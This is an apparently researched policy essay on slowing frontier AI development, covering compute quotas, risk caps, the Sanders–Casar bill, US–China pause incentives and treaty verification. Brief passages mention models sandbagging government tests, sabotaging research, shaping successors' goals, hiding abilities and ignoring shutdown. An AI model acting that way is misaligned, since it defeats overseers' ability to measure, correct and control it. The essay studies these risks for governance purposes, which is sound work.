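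With the minimum shares, a company that owns 100,000 chips would use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for making its models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from those 25,000 chips. If it used them to improve its models, it would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. But a company might keep its best methods out of research it had to publish, which would make the safety work less useful. The project would therefore begin with a safety research share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules worked. Even then, the project assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips.

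A fixed share also limits research less as a company buys more chips. Suppose the rule cuts a company's research from 50,000 chips to 5,000. If its total supply grows 2.5 times a year, the 5 per cent share will be back to 50,000 chips after two and a half years. The project would have the government test models regularly and adjust the shares. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but auditors could give a model extra training on research tasks and see whether its score jumped suspiciously.

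Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, the nine-month rule matters most if AI research speeds up sharply, so people who doubt this will happen can accept the rule without expecting much of a burden. It would also give the public access to new models before AI companies could use them for research, and delay when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. The hard part is deciding what counts as AI research, since an engineer who asks the newest model to fix a slow database may be helping a customer or preparing the next training run.

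In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress to test the shorter waits that Amodei favours. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If each day of waiting continued to delay superintelligence by about two days, a nine-month wait would delay it by about a year and a half. That is a rough guess, because the delay per day of waiting was already lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one.

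### Is 1 per cent a month the right limit?

A cap on risk would limit the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. Outside assessors, with about as much access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and set a maximum for the average. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer but less efficient design. Under the minimum shares, it would gain nothing by doing either.

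To illustrate the cap, the AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from doing all of a company's coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance of a takeover. The cap reduces that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project says this means an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three leading companies.

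The arithmetic is right. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. A 40 per cent cap on total risk sets this chance at 60 per cent, which gives a monthly risk of 0.94 per cent for each company. Dividing 40 per cent by 54 gives 0.74 per cent, which is slightly too low because each month's risk matters only if no takeover has already happened. By the same formula, a total risk of 75 per cent comes to about 2.5 per cent a month, so the cap would require each company to cut its monthly risk by more than half.

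But the process takes 18 months at full speed, and a cap is supposed to slow it down. If it took 30 months, each company would have to keep its risk below 0.6 per cent a month for the total to stay at 40 per cent. A monthly limit of 1 per cent would then allow a total risk of about 60 per cent.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the numbers only as an example. In a footnote, it adds that even the moment of takeover is hard to define. It might come when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only when a billion people are dead. Assessors who used the earlier point would probably report higher risks, but governments might be powerless by the later one.

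Assessors would also disagree. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.4 and 4 per cent. The average is 1.5 per cent, so the company has to slow down, although two of the three think it is well within the limit. If the government gives the most worried assessor half as much weight as the others, the average falls to exactly 1 per cent and the company can continue. A government could use such choices to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule on compute that applied to everyone equally. Nobody has much practice at putting numbers on these risks, and METR's existing report on risks at the leading companies gives none.

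Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, 1 per cent a month would be a very loose limit. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Spread evenly over a month, 1 per cent is about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and an AI failure could disempower or kill everyone.

### When should the limits start?

The project is confident that strict limits should begin at about the point when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits would clearly be good now, while others expect them to make little difference or help slightly. If a government waits until everyone agrees that AI has passed that point, more dangerous abilities may arrive first.

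They all want to start trials immediately, for example by having companies spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on published safety research. The project thinks the US government could order a pause today with little preparation, but creating an agency that can force companies to undergo audits may require an act of Congress. Preparing for limits doesn't require halting data centre construction. In its response to the employees' letter, the think tank IFP recommended working with China on ways to check each other's AI development, and it also recommended that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America.

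### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September goes much further than any of these options. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence. Companies would also have to pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had set rules and could review models. The agency would monitor frontier systems from training onwards. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

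A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Unlike the ban, the pause would end once a condition was met, but meeting it could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, even though people had understood mortgages for centuries. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence might work faster, since companies losing money would press it to finish, but that pressure could also lead it to approve weak rules.

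### Can anyone apply the definition?

The summary's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that met either would be illegal. One part covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a far lower threshold than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Current models already write software, translate, pass professional exams and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A prosecutor could argue that these tasks amount to a broad range, and a company could respond by listing the tasks its model still does badly.

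The result also depends on which humans the model has to match. A model might write contracts better than most adults but worse than a good lawyer, and the summary doesn't specify which comparison counts. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill, describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability and doesn't mention matching it. Under the summary's stricter wording, the ban might apply to models already on sale.

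The other part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly. An agency would have to infer it from tests of smaller abilities, such as hacking or self-copying, and a deceptive model might hide those abilities.

The bill prohibits developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, but developers usually learn what a model can do after they have trained it. To obey the law, they would need a limit they could measure beforehand, such as the amount of training compute, or tests during training that told them when to stop. The agency could set such limits, since Congress often leaves technical details to regulators. Without them, the prison penalty would be hard to enforce, because American courts can strike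 down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid.

The sponsors may want a broad definition because a narrow one could miss a dangerous system that was unusually weak at some ordinary task. They could keep most of that protection by using the broad definition to decide which models the agency examines, and reserving criminal penalties for companies that exceed a published limit or refuse an examination.

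### Could the bill pass?

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". But the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Democrats won both houses in November, so its chances of a hearing should improve in January, though the sponsors will have to reintroduce it because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. If opponents filibuster, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to proceed. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

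Weaker bills are easier to pass. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore them. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a more comprehensive bill for the new Congress.

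### What Amodei wants from Congress

Over the year, Amodei has called for the government to have more power over AI development. In June he wanted it to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and by November he also wanted it to be able to block a training run inside a company. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally, and a qualified agency could stop any model whose safeguards hadn't kept pace with its abilities. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train".

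In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers limits based on what models can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. Such limits are also more convenient for a company that wants to keep buying chips. Like the AI Futures Project's risk cap, they depend heavily on the testers' judgement.

Both Amodei's proposed law and the Sanders–Casar bill would let officials stop a company from training a model. Amodei rejects a general pause, and under his law the company could resume once its safeguards were good enough, while other companies carried on. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop all advanced AI development, then let it resume under supervision, but would never allow superintelligence. The two laws would therefore lead to very different results even if the same agency enforced them.

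Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and let states be stricter in most areas. Companies that followed the rules could still be sued for harm their models caused.

### What the US government can already do

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models without passing a new law. The Commerce Department used existing export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

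An executive order from the same month had set up what it called a voluntary framework, in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

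These powers are quick to use, but they work much better for restricting releases than for restricting training. A company that uses a new model only inside its own American data centres may not be exporting anything, so it could keep using the model to build a stronger one. Giving foreign employees access can count as an export, however.

Companies also can't tell in advance what will get a model blocked. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Amodei wants a defined procedure and safeguards against political favouritism. Any company would want these, but they would also help the public judge whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

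### The administration's case against binding limits

Trump's main argument is that the United States must not fall behind China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind, Reuters reported. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He has also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and signed an order to limit state AI laws, arguing that companies can't work well under fifty sets of rules.

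The administration prefers voluntary commitments. The heads of AI companies signed its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, encourages the whole industry to let outside evaluators work inside companies. An accord like this takes much less time to adopt than a law, and the parties can change it quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

Amodei's experience gives some support to this approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that a fixed list of safety requirements can leave out the biggest risks while requirements that matter little take up 95 per cent of the effort. He says this has happened with Anthropic's voluntary rules, which are far easier to change than a law. This is a good argument against a long checklist, but a weaker one against the AI Futures Project's pause, which needs only a few rules, or against a law that lets an agency update its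 tests.

Competition with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone, but doesn't rule out a short slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models and methods. The project proposes using that year to improve security and safety, and letting American companies speed up again if China is about to overtake them.

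## What would an agreement between countries need?

The usual objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would carry on. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. To answer this objection, an agreement would have to bind both countries, let each check on the other, and leave each enough time to respond if the other cheated.

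### How far behind is China?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) uses an estimate that the best American models were about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, while the AI Futures Project expects it to take about a year.

If American companies paused, China could plausibly take a year to catch up even if it is only six months behind, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose China is 6 points behind on some measure of AI progress and gains a point a month, 0.8 from copying American work and 0.2 from its own research. Once American companies stop, the gains from copying shrink as the gap closes. With 3 points to go, China gains only 0.6 a month in total, and it draws level after about 12 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan,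 2026) uses a more detailed version of this calculation and attributes 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress to copying. Nobody has measured that share. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

A one-year pause by the United States alone might reduce the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a joint pause. Gan's estimates all start from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 per cent risk for a single country developing AI at full speed. When both countries race at full speed, the risk is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause cuts it to 29 per cent if only the leader stops and 27 per cent if both do. After that, the follower overtakes a leader that has stopped alone, but a joint pause can continue, and after two years it lowers the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the top human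 experts ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using it defensively. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the risk after a two-year joint pause is still 79 per cent.

In the same model, rules that only one country adopts can increase global risk. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk raises it from 80 to 97 per cent, and a delay on using new models for research raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the worst time.

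### What has China said?

China's first response to the American talk of pacing was hostile. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had not offered China equal terms. His essay also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Experts quoted by Qi thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not aimed to contain China.

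Chinese officials have talked about the dangers too. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system for managing AI security risks, and President Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI.

Amodei has since said that the industry shouldn't pause unilaterally, but that a truly global pause would be different if countries could verify it and China took part, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor refused, but said that countries should promptly improve measures against loss of control and that China supported discussing AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, according to Zhang's *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*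 (2026).

### The autumn talks

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence.

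Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

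None of these announcements limits the development of AI. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was probably many years behind in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

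### When would both countries want a pause?

China might stop because stopping is in its own interest. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when that would be true of two rival states. They find that it depends on how far one state is ahead of the other, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

Here is a simplified version with invented odds. Two equal countries each choose to race or to pause and make their AI safe first. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms each country by *C*, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. The table gives one country's expected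 result.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| Race | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is below 1.5, racing is better whatever the rival does. If it is above 7.5, pausing is always better, so neither country needs a treaty. Between those values, each country wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Inspections could help most here, because each side only needs to know that the other has stopped.

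They also describe a case called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear of a catastrophe and the trailing country races to overtake it. Johnson and others expect China to do this. The temptation to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level, and weaker when the loser still benefits from the winner's AI. If losing safely is worth 0.3 in the example, the two values of *C* fall from 1.5 and 7.5 to 0.75 and about 5.

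The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues based that figure on surveys of AI researchers, but governments act on their own beliefs. If a government thinks the risk is 1.5 per cent, *C* has to exceed 24 before it prefers a joint pause to racing ahead alone. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, would presumably put the risk lower still. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as dangerous, but much of their evidence comes from American polls and open letters, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. They also make the generous assumption that a pause removes the risk completely.

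### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. They would offer all other countries security and access to AI in return for joining, and impose sanctions if those offers failed. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

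The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for any other run above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore train a model without the required approval and go unnoticed, but it could hardly train a prohibited one.

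The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could disrupt its work.

Scher and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages, and they expect the halt to last until researchers know how to prevent a catastrophe, possibly for decades. They admit that the treaty would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also warn that further AI progress could make the treaty less effective. They wanted to stop development before AI could automate AI research, but AI systems already do a growing share of that research. If existing models stayed in use, a secret project could use them for the research that the treaty would ban.

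### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would let AI become far more capable before a pause. In this scenario, which Gan summarises, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stops | When the treaty takes effect | 2035 |
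| Most capable AI allowed | Roughly today's | As good as top human experts |
| Training | Nothing new above 10²⁴ operations | Only in audited clusters of chips |
| AI research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Open to inspection during the pause |
| Length of the halt | Possibly decades | Five years |

Under Plan A, people would get much more useful AI, safety researchers could study systems closer to the ones they fear, and the pause would have a planned end. But cheating would be more tempting, because a country that secretly used expert-level AI for research could move very fast. Gan assumes that research would go about ten times as fast with AI better than top experts in every field as with the first AI able to automate machine learning engineering. The 2029 agreement could also come too late, because some of the project's members expect AI to reach the point where they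 want strict limits as early as 2027.

### How would inspectors check?

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could register each chip there and record every later owner. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, recommend such a register worldwide and identity checks on buyers. To find chips that companies have already sold, Scher and colleagues would use supply chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spies.

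Large sites are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 homes. A secret site with 1,000 chips would use no more electricity than a factory. It could soon complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit, but a run a thousand times larger, closer to the frontier, would take about 32 years. Inspectors could therefore miss quite a few small sites without letting anyone train a new frontier model from scratch.

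Countries would then have to find out how the registered chips were being used. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. Serving customers takes small groups of chips, which handle separate requests and exchange much less data with other groups. Inspectors could monitor this traffic to detect large training runs, or physically limit the connections between groups to prevent them.

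Inspectors could also check a developer's records. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether the result nearly matched the later copy. That would show whether the developer had described the run honestly, though it wouldn't reveal a second run somewhere else.

Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers train it on the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. A company could claim it was using its chips to write code for customers when it was using them to produce training data for its next model.

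Chips could eventually do some of the checking. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that need a licence to keep running, or that stop after a set number of operations, but they admit some of this hardware isn't ready. Until it is, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors constant physical access. A government may see that as a spying risk, since an inspector who understands how a model works may learn how to copy it.

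Research is the hardest part to check, because a new algorithm may exist only in someone's notes. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. About half of the improvements Peter Barnett studied needed no more than half of the chips the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. If algorithms kept improving at the rate he cites, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that needs 27 times as much compute today. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have experts lower the compute limit whenever tests showed that developers could reach the same ability with less.

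### Why is there less time to respond later?

If countries keep adding chips during a pause, a secret effort to resume development, known as a breakout, takes less time. Suppose a breakout would take 24 months today and its speed depends only on compute. It would take 12 months if compute doubled, and 6 if compute doubled again. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout would find it in time today, but after two doublings they would be four months too late.

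Gan's model gives a slower decline, because doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute. A follower also makes most of its initial progress by copying, which extra chips don't speed up. The table shows the results if compute doubles every six months. Its last column gives the longest average time that inspectors could take to find a breakout and still deter one.

| Months into the pause | Compute compared with the start | Months a breakout needs to catch up | Average months to find a breakout |
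|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.7 | 15 |

Inspections that take 31 months on average to discover a breakout can deter one that needs 12 months to succeed, because some discoveries come early. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1 to each. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it resumes development and the cheating country gets 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to lower the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as keeping to the pause.

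As a breakout gets faster, inspectors have to find it sooner, which costs more. With these numbers, inspections that find a breakout in less than 18 months on average would cost each country more than the pause is worth to it, so neither would pay for them. The agreement could therefore last until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could never start. If resuming development took two months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months.

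A closer race makes an agreement harder to reach. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement could begin at Gan's standard inspection cost. Export controls that keep China short of chips might therefore make a pause easier to enforce, even though they give China a reason to distrust it. Joint safety research would also help, because the pause would be worth more to both countries if each had to do as much safety research as the leader does. The agreement could then last 25.5 months.

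Deterrence is a weak standard, however, because a country with a 32 per cent chance of being caught would still succeed 68 per cent of the time if it cheated. To cut that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a breakout in about five months on average, which would cost more than three times what the pause is worth to each country.

The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. If the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent, as in Gan's full scenario, the leader would at first rather let the follower go ahead than race. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

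The exact dates are not very reliable, since Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration. Gan also assumes that being overtaken matters. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader did nothing for three years, the leader would still be first to build AI better than the top experts, because the follower would have nobody left to copy. A breakout would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

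The underlying problem is more certain, and it is serious for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Countries could reduce it by limiting how many new chips they make, which would also prevent much of an overhang. In Gan's model, a breakout would still take 12 months if compute stopped growing, but in practice better algorithms could shorten that time.

### How would an agreement end?

Finke looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only specify how a country can leave. These treaties are a poor model for an AI agreement, because limiting development means giving up large benefits, and most supporters of a limit want to lift it once AI is safe.

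A good condition for lifting the limit would be met when the danger had fallen. Countries would also have to agree on whether it had been met, and each would want to keep some control over its own policy. These aims conflict. A five-year limit would have a clear end, but AI might be no safer by then. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but companies would have a strong reason to influence it, and a government might not accept its verdict. Scher and colleagues' condition, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, has the same weaknesses as a panel.

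Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and an organisation set up at the start would use that time to decide what conditions must be met before development can safely continue. Countries would then raise the compute limit in steps. This lets them sign before settling their hardest disagreement, over what counts as safe, but if they still disagreed at the deadline, companies that had prepared for it could start training immediately.

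A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a non-member was about to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have a chance to stay ahead of that country. A member leaving for its own advantage could use those months to prepare its chips and data, so inspections would have to continue until the notice ran out. The notice period wouldn't protect the others from a country that secretly stopped complying.
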